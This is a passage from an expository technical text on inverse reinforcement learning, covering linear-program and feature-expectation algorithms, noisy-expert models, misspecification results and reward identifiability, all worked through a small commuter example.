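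Checking only sampled states raises a similar worry, since the inequalities might fail at states that weren't sampled. Much later, Kamoutsi and colleagues, in *Randomized Algorithms and PAC Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Spaces*, derived probabilistic guarantees for sampled constraints with linear features, including a bound for when the observer has only a finite set of demonstrations. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* considers an observer who has to learn the transition probabilities by sampling and wants the entire feasible set of rewards, not just one. For this observer, linear structure in both the rewards and the dynamics isn't enough to estimate the set efficiently when there are many states.

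### The trajectory algorithm

In the third algorithm, the observer has $M$ recordings of the expert, each $H$ steps long, and can find an optimal policy in the environment for any reward function. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Estimate the expert's value for each feature by adding up the discounted feature over each recording and averaging:
$$\hat V_i^{E} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\phi_i(s_t^m).$$
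For any weights, the expert's estimated value is then $\hat V^E = \sum_i \alpha_i \hat V_i^E$.
2. Choose a random policy $\pi_1$ and calculate or simulate its value for each feature in the same way.
3. Find the weights that favour the expert most over the $k$ policies found so far, by maximizing $\sum_{j=1}^{k} p\big(\hat V^E - V^{\pi_j}\big)$ with every weight between −1 and 1.
4. Find the best policy under those weights.
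5. Add it to the list and return to step 3.

The first two algorithms compare the expert's action with other single actions, but this one compares the expert's policy with other whole policies. There are far too many policies to list, so the algorithm adds them one at a time. It each time adds the policy with the highest value under the current weights, because that is the most useful comparison.

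The commuter's environment is small enough to work through by hand. If each state has its own feature and every recording starts at the office, the value of a policy for a feature is the expected discounted number of visits to that feature's state. Only four different outcomes are possible.

| What she does from the office | Office | Road | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for home and stays there (the expert) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
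| Stays at the office | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads for home, but goes out again on arrival | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Sets off, but turns round on the road | 2.78 | 2.22 | 0 |

Suppose the first policy on the list is to stay at the office. Compared with that policy, the expert makes 4 fewer visits to the office, 1 more to the road and 3 more to home, so step 3 sets the weights to −1, 1 and 1. Under these weights, two policies tie for best, the expert's and the one that goes out again on arrival. If the planner returns the policy that goes out again, the next round sets the weights to −1, −1 and 1, and the expert's policy becomes the unique best. The tabular program gives these same rewards for small $\lambda$. But if the planner returns the expert's own policy in the first round, adding it to the list changes nothing, because the expert has no advantage over herself. The weights stay at −1, 1 and 1, and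 the observer concludes that she likes traffic as much as being at home. Both answers are in the feasible set, and which one the observer reaches depends on how the planner breaks the tie.

It is less clear when the algorithm should stop. In Choi and Kim's version, it stops when the new policy's value, under the current weights, is at most $\epsilon$ below the expert's. But the new policy is optimal under those weights, so apart from estimation errors its value can't be below the expert's, and the algorithm would always stop after one round. The Gradient gives the simpler rule of stopping after a large number of rounds. Each round also requires solving a full planning problem. Parr calls the algorithm not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

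### The mountain car and the continuous gridworld

Ng and Russell tested the second algorithm on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must reach the top of a hill but its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The state is the car's position and velocity, both continuous. The true reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top, with no discounting. According to Shaz-5's account of the experiment, the features are 26 Gaussian functions (smooth bumps centred at different points) of the car's position alone, so the algorithm searches for 26 weights.

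Ng and Russell tested the third algorithm on a continuous version of the 5-by-5 board. The agent moves in a unit square, and each action takes it 0.2 in one of the compass directions, plus some noise. The true reward is 1 in the corner region where both coordinates are between 0.8 and 1, which is the size of one square of the original board, and 0 everywhere else. The region isn't absorbing, so the agent has to stay there to keep collecting the reward. The features are again Gaussian bumps, this time in two dimensions.

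Shaz-5 repeated both tests. The recovered reward captured the structure of the true one for the mountain car, and the solutions were reasonable for the continuous gridworld, though Shaz-5 gives no measure of the fit in either case. The true reward in both tests has a sharp edge, which a finite sum of smooth bumps can only approximate, so they test the methods on rewards that the features can't express exactly. They are still favourable tests in another respect. The mountain car's features, like its true reward, depend only on position, so whoever chose them had already ruled out velocity as something the driver might care about. With a discount factor below 1, adding 1 to the reward everywhere would turn the mountain-car reward into 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Both tests therefore have the same pattern as the tabular gridworld, a single goal in an otherwise neutral space.

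### Feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng gave the rows of the commuter's table a name. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of all the features when the agent follows it:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

The expectation covers the random choice of starting state as well as the random transitions. Abbeel and Ng write $w$ for the weights, so the reward is $w\cdot\phi(s)$. The weights are constant and can move outside the expectation, so the value of a policy, averaged over starting states, is

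$$E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big] = w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

With the commuter's true weights of 0, −1 and 1, the four rows of the table have values of 2, 0, −1 and −2.22. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every reward that is a weighted sum of the features. So an apprentice who matches the expert's feature expectations does exactly as well as the expert, whatever the expert's weights are.

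Ng and Russell's third algorithm already compares policies by their totals for each feature. What Abbeel and Ng added in 2004, along with the name, is a guarantee for an approximate match. Let $\mu_E$ be the expert's feature expectations, and suppose that the distance $\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2$ is at most $\epsilon$. Suppose also that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, which implies that the length $\|w\|_2$ of the weight vector is at most 1. Then

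$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| = |w\cdot(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E)| \le \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \le \epsilon.$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. If the observer knows only that the length of $w$ is at most 1, this bound is the best possible. *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2021) proves that the largest difference in value over all such weights is exactly the distance between the feature expectations. The worst case is a weight vector that points from one to the other.

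### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has the same loop as the trajectory algorithm, with a different step for choosing the weights. Given the policies $\pi_0, \dots, \pi_{i-1}$ found so far, it solves

$$\text{maximize } t \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\mu_E \ge w\cdot\mu(\pi_j) + t \ \text{ for all } j, \qquad \|w\|_2 \le 1.$$

The margin $t$ is the expert's lead over the closest rival policy, whereas Ng and Russell add up the leads over all the rivals. The limit on the length of $w$ makes maximizing $t$ a quadratic program, the same problem that a support vector machine solves. If $t$ is at most $\epsilon$, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it finds the best policy under the new weights, adds it to the rivals and repeats. This stopping rule works because it checks whether any allowed weights still separate the expert from the policies found in earlier rounds by more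 than $\epsilon$. Abbeel and Ng also give a projection version that needs no quadratic programming. It moves a point step by step towards $\mu_E$ and uses the vector from that point to $\mu_E$ as the next weights.

When the algorithm stops, it returns a list of policies, and for any admissible weights at least one of them is within $\epsilon$ of the expert. Since nobody knows the true weights, a designer can test the policies and pick one, or mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members' feature expectations, and some mixture comes within $\epsilon$ of $\mu_E$. With $k$ features, $k+1$ policies are always enough. The match holds on average over runs, and no policy in the mixture needs to resemble the expert.

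The algorithm stops after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $k/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Abbeel and Ng also bound the number of recordings. To end up within $\epsilon$ of the expert with probability at least $1-\delta$, it suffices to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trajectories. The proof bounds the error in the average of each feature, requires all $k$ averages to be accurate at once, and allows half of $\epsilon$ for estimation and half for the remaining margin. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, so an enormous environment needs no more demonstrations than a small one with the same number of features. If the features can't quite express the true reward, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in any state.

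Abbeel and Ng's first experiment used a 128-by-128 grid with a 30 per cent chance of a random move and a discount factor of 0.99. They divided the grid into 64 regions of 16 by 16 squares, each with its own feature and a 10 per cent chance of a positive reward. For this set-up, the formula requires about 100,000 trajectories to come within a tenth of the largest possible total reward with 95 per cent confidence. In practice, a few trajectories were enough to approach the expert's performance. The algorithm needed even fewer when it was given the regions that had rewards.

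Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with an imitator that copied the expert's action in states it had seen and acted at random elsewhere, and with two simpler policies that treated all squares in a region alike. The imitator needed far more demonstrations, and the region-based policies never reached the expert's level. The comparison favours the algorithm because it had the exact transition probabilities and the regions from which they had built the reward, while the methods that only copied actions did no planning. The comparison still shows that a small, correct set of features can replace many demonstrations.

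The second experiment was a driving simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, and could choose among three lanes or drive off the road on either side. One of the researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. The algorithm then ran for 30 rounds, and Abbeel and Ng picked a policy by inspection. The table shows the results for collisions, with the feature expectations scaled so that 1 would mean colliding all the time.

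| Style | Demonstrator's collisions | Learned policy's collisions | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane nasty: return to the road to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
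| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

In every case, the learned policy reproduced the style. There was no true reward to score the policies against, since the demonstrators simply drove.

Abbeel and Ng say that the weights generally make intuitive sense, but that their theory guarantees nothing about them. The last two drivers hit other cars equally often, one on purpose and the other through indifference, and the weight on collisions is more than ten times as large for the first. Other weights are less clear evidence of what a driver wants. The nasty driver's only aim was to hit cars, but the recovered reward also includes a penalty of 0.1098 for driving off the road on the left. A driver who cared only about collisions would avoid that area anyway, because there are no cars to hit there.

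### Matching the expert without finding the reward

The guarantee depends only on feature expectations, so the weights are used to find the next policy. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes them as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far, and the planner then searches for a policy that the classifier would label as the expert's. *Non-adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning Via Successor Feature Matching* drops the weights and never learns a reward function. Its algorithm adjusts the policy directly to shrink the gap between the learner's features and the expert's.

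Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can match the commuter perfectly with a reward that is badly wrong. If the algorithm again starts with the policy of staying at the office, the difference between the expert's feature expectations and this policy's is (−4, 1, 3). Scaling this difference to length 1 gives weights of −0.78, 0.20 and 0.59. The best policy under these weights is the commuter's own, so the margin falls to zero and the algorithm stops. On a scale where the office is 0 and home is 1, the recovered reward for the road is 0.71, but the true reward is −1.

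The mistake does no harm in the original traffic. But once the roadworks begin, an agent with the recovered reward sets off while the commuter stays at the office, and it does as badly as if it had copied her old policy.

Reusing the recorded feature expectations doesn't help, because they depend on the transition probabilities as well as on the policy. Heading for home used to produce (1, 1, 3). With the roadworks it produces (1, 2.22, 1.78), and no policy reaches the old target. An apprentice that got as close to it as possible would still set off almost every time, since staying at the office, at (5, 0, 0), is much further away. The commuter's own feature expectations are now (5, 0, 0), but the observer has no recording of them. Abbeel and Ng's inequality still holds in the new traffic if $\mu_E$ stands for the feature expectations of her new behaviour. The observer could calculate those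 in advance only with the reward, which the algorithm never had to find.

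## What happens when the expert is not optimal?

If the expert chooses a suboptimal action in even one state, the true reward violates the constraints of Ng and Russell's tabular linear program, and every other informative reward may violate them too.

### One mistake

In the four-state example, the expert goes left from A to B instead of right to C, which gives the single condition $R(B) \ge R(C)$. If we add a second start state with the same two options and the expert goes right there, we also get $R(C) \ge R(B)$, so the two rewards must be equal. Both margins are then zero, so for any positive $\lambda$ the program returns a reward of zero in every state.

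The expert may like B far more than C and have made one mistake. Ninety-nine left turns and one right turn would give the same zero reward, because the constraints don't depend on how often the expert made each choice. Setting $\lambda$ too high also gives zero, so a user who sees this result may adjust $\lambda$ when the cause is the expert's inconsistent choices.

The feature-based version gives violations double weight instead of forbidding them. Suppose each state has its own feature and the expert goes left in $n$ start states and right in $m$, and write $d$ for $R(B)-R(C)$. If $d$ is positive, each left turn adds $2d$ to the score and each right turn subtracts $4d$, for a total of $2d(n-2m)$. The program therefore assigns B a higher reward than C only if left turns outnumber right turns by more than two to one, a threshold set entirely by the factor of 2 in the penalty. If seven of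 ten turns are left, the program makes $d$ as large as the bounds allow, but if only six are, it sets $d$ to zero.

Ratliff and colleagues explicitly addressed suboptimal behaviour in 2006. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the 2006 method adds slack variables, which measure how far each constraint fails, and looks for a reward under which no other policy does much better than the expert's. Abbeel and Ng had already assumed only that the expert is trying to optimize a reward, "without necessarily succeeding". Their guarantee still holds when the expert makes mistakes, but it covers only matching the expert's actual performance, which those mistakes lower.

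### Experts who choose with noise

A different repair gives every action some probability and makes better actions more likely. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) combines prior knowledge about rewards with the evidence of the expert's actions, and produces a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. Their model of the expert is

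$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}},$$

where $Q^*$ is the Q-value if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Later authors call this expert Boltzmann-rational. With $\beta = 0$, the expert picks actions at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the choices approach strict optimality. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution over rewards after observing actions $a_i$ in states $s_i$:

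$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

Contradictory choices now weaken the evidence but don't eliminate it. In the four-state example, the gap between the two Q-values at a start state is exactly $d$. With $\beta = 1$, one left turn and one right turn have a joint probability of 0.25 if $d = 0$, and 0.197 if $d = \pm 1$. Indifference explains these choices best, but a preference of that size in either direction is nearly as plausible.

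The expert's errors also provide information about the reward if their frequency depends on how much reward they lose. Suppose the commuter is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$. If her road reward is −1, the Q-value gap at home is 2, and she goes out again 12 per cent of the time. If the road reward is 0, the gap is 1, and she goes out 27 per cent of the time. A strictly optimal commuter would never go out in either case, so her behaviour would not distinguish the two rewards.

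In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues derived a similar model using feature expectations. Many policies can match the expert's feature expectations, and many rewards can lead to those policies. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most random behaviour that still matches, on the grounds that anything less random would add assumptions the data do not support. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the later version, which counts only the randomness in the agent's actions. Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories would also count the randomness in transitions, so the method would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

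The algorithm attaches a weight to each feature as a penalty for failing to match it. It alternates between finding the best policy for the current weights and adjusting the weights to reduce the mismatch. The final weights serve as the recovered reward. The expert in this model maximizes

$$E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big], \qquad H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

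The entropy $H$ is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Each unit of entropy counts as much as $\alpha$ units of reward.

In any one state, this expert chooses probabilities to maximize the sum of $\pi(a \mid s)\,[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)]$ over the actions. At the best choice, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the bracket must have the same value for every action. It follows that

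$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b).$$

The Q-values here include future entropy bonuses and allow for future randomness:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha}.$$

This entropy-regularized expert's action frequencies reflect how strongly it prefers one action to another. The second equation in the solution shows that the ratio of two actions' frequencies gives the size of the gap between their Q-values, whereas a strictly optimal expert reveals only the sign of that gap. The gaps depend on transition probabilities as well as rewards, so they are not enough to determine the reward.

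The table compares the methods on the four-state example with ten start states. The first two result columns assume that each reward lies between −1 and 1 and that the strict program uses a small positive $\lambda$. The last column gives $\log(n/m)$, the value of $d$ that makes the observed choices most probable when $\beta$ or $1/\alpha$ is 1.

| Left turns, right turns | $d$ with strict constraints | $d$ with doubled penalty | $d$ with a noisy expert |
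|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 2 | 2 | no finite value |
| 9, 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.20 |
| 7, 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 6, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The noisy model gives graded answers, but it has no finite estimate for an expert who never errs, because a stronger preference always makes perfect choices more probable. A prior or a bound must then limit the estimate. Gleave and Toyer stress that any set of demonstrations is possible under the model, which is useful in practice because people often fall short of the optimum in complex tasks. They also report that maximum-entropy methods had scaled to large environments, while Bayesian methods had worked only in fairly simple ones.

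### Errors with a pattern

In this example, both noisy models use only the total numbers of left and right turns. Suppose the three right turns out of ten all happen where a hedge hides the way to B. The expert then turns right only because the way is hidden, and would go left every time if someone cut the hedge. Both models would still give a 30 per cent chance of turning right in every start state, and a mild preference for B.

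Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give a human example in a post for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning. Alice has nine days to write a paper and cares about finishing it. Working lowers her utility by 1 unit each time, and finishing early is slightly better, so a rational agent would either start on the first day or never start. Alice waits until the last day. After six days of waiting, an algorithm that assumes optimal choice plus random noise is very confident that she values the paper at less than 1 unit. When she finally writes it, the estimate returns to about where it began, because the algorithm now attributes the whole sequence to heavy noise.

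A second algorithm allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards and so keep putting things off. This algorithm never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring. Including the bias in the model is the most direct way to handle systematic error, and it works here because Steinhardt and Evans knew which bias to include.

Accurate prediction is a poor check on whether the model is right. In another of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boredom predicts 99 per cent of the actions correctly. A model with the right goal but small errors about how the task leads to it could easily do worse. The first model's error would show only when a short cut to the goal appeared and the model wrongly predicted that the person would ignore it.

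### Preferences and irrationality together

An observer who doesn't know the bias in advance can't infer both the bias and the reward from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call the link between reward and behaviour a planner, a function $p$ that turns a reward $R$ into a policy. The observer sees only the policy $\pi$ and tries to find the planner and reward that produced it, with $p(R) = \pi$. If the planner is unrestricted, every reward fits, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward.

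One would expect simplicity to rule out such contrivances. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and argue that it does the opposite. Any pair contains enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Several absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero;
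- a planner that takes whichever action pays most immediately, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 otherwise;
- a planner that takes whichever action pays least, with the negative of that reward.

A realistic account of a person needs more detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay and why the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, supported by qualitative reasons, and their results depend on a "reasonable" choice of programming language.

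Their argument about reversed preferences assumes much less. Any planner $p$ and reward $R$ can both be reversed, so that the new planner does with $-R$ what the old one did with $R$. This leaves the policy unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the description. The commuter who likes home and chooses well is then about as simple to describe as one who hates home and reliably chooses what is worst for her, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

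Armstrong and Mindermann respond to their own result by arguing that observers need normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which behaviour alone cannot supply. People seem to have these assumptions already, since they often agree about when someone is acting against their own interests, though Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. They also point to *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, then under anonymous review, as a promising first attempt. Its learned planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to a systematically irrational agent. This starting point acts as a normative assumption because it is far from the reversed planner.

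### A model that is slightly wrong

In practice, observers choose a model of the expert and hope it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which departures from the chosen model still lead to an acceptable reward. They find that none do if the model assumes strict optimality. The Boltzmann model still yields a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the expert gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often in every state, whatever the exact frequencies.

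This condition distinguishes random slips from systematic mistakes. An expert who goes left six times in ten by chance meets it, whatever causes the slips. Alice does not, because she does the wrong thing in most of the states she passes through. If the observer wants the recovered reward to rank all policies correctly, and not just identify the best ones, the value of $\beta$ is the only part of the Boltzmann model that can be wrong. That error is harmless because halving $\beta$ while doubling the reward leaves behaviour unchanged.

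Skalse and Abate's second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures how large the mistakes can be. It uses a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. They prove that for any model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, including both noisy models, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can make the distance between the inferred and true rewards close to 1.

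Two experts who are nearly indifferent can have opposite preferences and still be hard to tell apart. With $\beta = 1$, an expert with $d = 0.01$ goes left 50.25 per cent of the time, and one with $d = -0.01$ goes left 49.75 per cent of the time. An observer would need tens of thousands of choices to distinguish them. The distance ignores the size of rewards, so reversing this faint preference counts as much as reversing a strong one, even though someone who acted on the wrong sign would lose very little. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all rewards, but it does not show that typical errors are large.

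The result for the discount factor is more surprising. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking of policies. Two years later, they proved that no such guarantee exists. The proof uses rewards that may depend on the next state as well. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, never changes behaviour when $\gamma$ is the expert's discount factor, because the additions cancel along a trajectory. If the observer uses $\gamma_1$ and the true factor is $\gamma_2$, the addition splits into two parts:

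$$\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma_2\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\Phi(s').$$

The bracketed part is harmless, but the last term is a real reward. Even if $\gamma_1 - \gamma_2$ is only 0.001, that term dominates when $\Phi$ is large enough. They prove a similar result for small errors in the transition probabilities.

Ng and Russell's rewards are bounded and depend only on the current state, which leaves much less room for this construction, so the commuter's case is milder. With her office and home rewards fixed at 0 and 1, an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.8 concludes that the road reward lies between −0.75 and 1, which excludes the true value of −1. With any assumed factor above about 0.57, the range includes the true value. Skalse and Abate suggest getting around their theorems by restricting the set of rewards, but warn that the restricted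 set must include the true reward. They also recommend using algorithms designed to withstand a wrong model and combining behaviour with other sources of data.

### Would more environments help?

If the model of the expert is right and her errors are random, more observations average the errors out, and new environments add new comparisons. If the model is wrong, the extra data may not correct the estimate. The earlier observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 is an example. In a second environment, roadworks cut the chance of getting home in a given step to 0.2. The commuter now stays at the office, though she would still head for home if she were already on the road. With the correct discount factor, the two environments together place the road reward between −1.25 and −0.8. With the wrong one, they place it between −0.5 and −0.2. The second environment has narrowed the observer's estimate,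 but the estimate is still wrong and nothing in the data conflicts with it.

Further environments can expose the error. If the chance of getting home is 0.3, the commuter sets off. If it is 0.15, she turns back when she finds herself on the road. Under the wrong discount factor, the first choice requires a road reward of at least −0.3 and the second requires one of at most −0.35. No value satisfies both, so only constant rewards remain, and the linear program returns zero, as it did after the expert's wrong turn. The observer can then infer that some assumption is false, but not whether the fault lies in the discount factor, the transition probabilities or the commuter's rationality.

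Observing the expert in more environments can never rule out reversed preferences. A planner that minimises its reward, paired with the negative of the true reward, reproduces the expert's behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat irrationality as a separate source of ambiguity that observing an agent in many tasks need not remove.

Steinhardt and Evans give a less artificial case. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available, perhaps because he expects to relapse whatever he does. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many circumstances, yet most people would hesitate to conclude that an assistant should offer him cigarettes. One proposal they mention for such cases is to give more weight to choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. An observer following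 it would need environments in which Bob has the chance to reflect, and would still have to assume that reflection brings his choices closer to his values.

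## Why can one environment not settle the reward?

Even if the expert is perfectly optimal, the observer's model of her is right, and the observer knows her action in every state, many reward functions still explain her behaviour. Some are the true reward in different units and would predict her behaviour correctly in any environment. Others match her behaviour only in the environment where the observer watched her, and more observation there cannot rule them out.

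### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. They prove that two reward functions are equivalent exactly when multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant turns one into the other. One can test this by shifting and rescaling each function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, then checking whether the results match. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

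Amin and Singh call this harmless freedom representational unidentifiability, and they include in it the constant reward, which no experiment can rule out.

Experimental unidentifiability means that rewards that aren't equivalent all fit the observed policy. The commuter's true rewards for office, road and home are 0, −1 and 1, which rescale to 0.5, 0 and 1. For small $\lambda$, the linear program's answer rescales to 0, 0 and 1, and for $\lambda$ between 1.69 and 2 it rescales to 0, 0.5 and 1. All three lead to the same behaviour in the commuter's original traffic, but because they express different preferences, any two of them lead to different behaviour in some other environment.

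Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, and from every square it takes a shortest path to a square called $x$ and stops there. A reward at $x$ alone would explain this behavior, but there could also be a reward at $y$, a square on the way to $x$ from some places. The reward at $y$ can't be too large compared with the one at $x$, because the agent moves on from $y$ when it could have stayed. A smaller reward at $y$ would make the agent pass through it whenever a shortest path allows, which is consistent with what the observer sees.

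Amin and Singh then move the walls to make new mazes. In one, the agent's route shows that $y$ is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4. If the other squares have no reward, an agent that reaches a square after $n$ steps and stays there collects $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$ times that square's reward. Choosing $y$ at 4 steps over $x$ at 11 therefore means $R(y) \ge \gamma^7 R(x)$. With a discount factor of 0.9, $R(y)$ must be at least about 48 per cent of $R(x)$.

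More demonstrations in the first maze could not have produced this information. Later recordings can fill in the agent's policy on squares the early ones miss, but once the policy is complete, every new recording repeats inequalities the observer already has. Many rewards must also share a policy, because the commuter has only eight possible policies (two actions in each of three states), while there are infinitely many rewards that differ in more than units.

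### A wrong turn in the four-state example

Experimental ambiguity does its damage when someone uses the learned reward elsewhere. In the four-state example, the expert goes left from A to B when going right would lead to C, and the discount factor is 0.5. Suppose C is nearly as good as B:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Learned reward, for $\lambda$ between 0 and 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

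The learned reward is in the feasible set and reproduces the expert's choice. In a new environment, left leads from A to D and right still leads to C. Under the learned reward, going left is worth 0 and going right is worth −1, so the agent goes to D. Under the true reward, going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 0.9, so the agent should go to C. An imitator that copied the expert's left turn would also go to D, so the learned reward is no improvement on copying.

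The margin objective causes the low estimate of C. The true margin is 0.2, but the program lowers C to −1 to get a margin of 4, and it would do the same for any expert who went left. Maximizing the margin picks one point from the feasible set but adds no evidence about which point is the true reward.

A more careful way of choosing the reward might not have avoided the mistake. If each reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, learning that C is no better than B lowers the expected reward of C from 0 to −1/3 and leaves that of D at 0. A planner with these beliefs would also go to D. But it would still assign a one-in-three probability to C being better, which might be reason enough to ask before acting, whereas the linear program returns −1 for C and 0 for D without any measure of uncertainty.

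### Features that always occur together

Describing states by features reduces the number of unknowns, but the same problem can remain. Suppose the observer describes the commuter's road with two features, driving and congestion, and has only watched her in the rush hour. Both features are 1 on the road and 0 elsewhere, so the road reward is the sum of their weights. With rewards of 0 for the office and 1 for home, the observer can infer from her behaviour that this sum lies between −3 and 1. Even if the observer knew that the sum was −1, they could not tell from her behaviour whether she disliked driving or congestion.

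The selection rules don't settle the reward either. A penalty on absolute weights is the same for weights of −1 and 0 as for 0 and −1. Abbeel and Ng's limit on the length of the weight vector makes their program split the weight equally, a convention that no evidence supports.

An observer can tell which explanation is right by watching her in an environment that separates the features. Suppose she can take an empty but slow detour, with a 0.2 chance of getting home at each step. As with the roadworks, setting off is worthwhile only if the reward on the road is above −0.8. If she dislikes congestion but not driving, the detour's reward is 0, and setting off gains her 1.78 compared with staying at the office. An observer who had attributed the whole −1 to driving would predict that she stays.

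*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this. A comparison of two trajectories depends on their difference in reward, which is the dot product of the weight vector and the difference in their feature totals. If no two possible trajectories have feature totals that differ in some direction, nothing in that environment can reveal the weights' component in that direction. On the commuter's road, the totals for driving and congestion are always equal, so raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 affects no comparison. Asking her to rank whole journeys would therefore reveal no more about the difference between these two weights than watching her would.

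The environment's layout determines how much of the reward stays hidden. The same paper compares two gridworlds with identical features but different layouts. Every reward that fits all the optimal demonstrations in the first also fits all those in the second, but some rewards fit only in the second, so an observer there would be left with more candidates.

### A noisy expert in one environment

One might blame the strictly optimal expert for all this, since her choices reveal only which action is better. An entropy-regularized expert also reveals by how much. If the reward may depend on the action, the formulas for her policy rearrange to

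$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\,V(s').$$

With enough observation, the observer can learn the first term on the right. The remaining unknown is the value function $V$, and Cao and colleagues prove that the policy contains no information about it. If we replace $V$ with any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the equation gives a reward. For an entropy-regularized agent with that reward, the expert's policy is optimal and $v$ is the value function.

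The proof needs only a short argument. Let $V$ be the true value function for the calculated reward, and let $g = (V - v)/\alpha$ be its scaled difference from $v$. Substituting the reward into the equation for the value function gives

$$e^{g(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\Big(\gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\,g(s')\Big).$$

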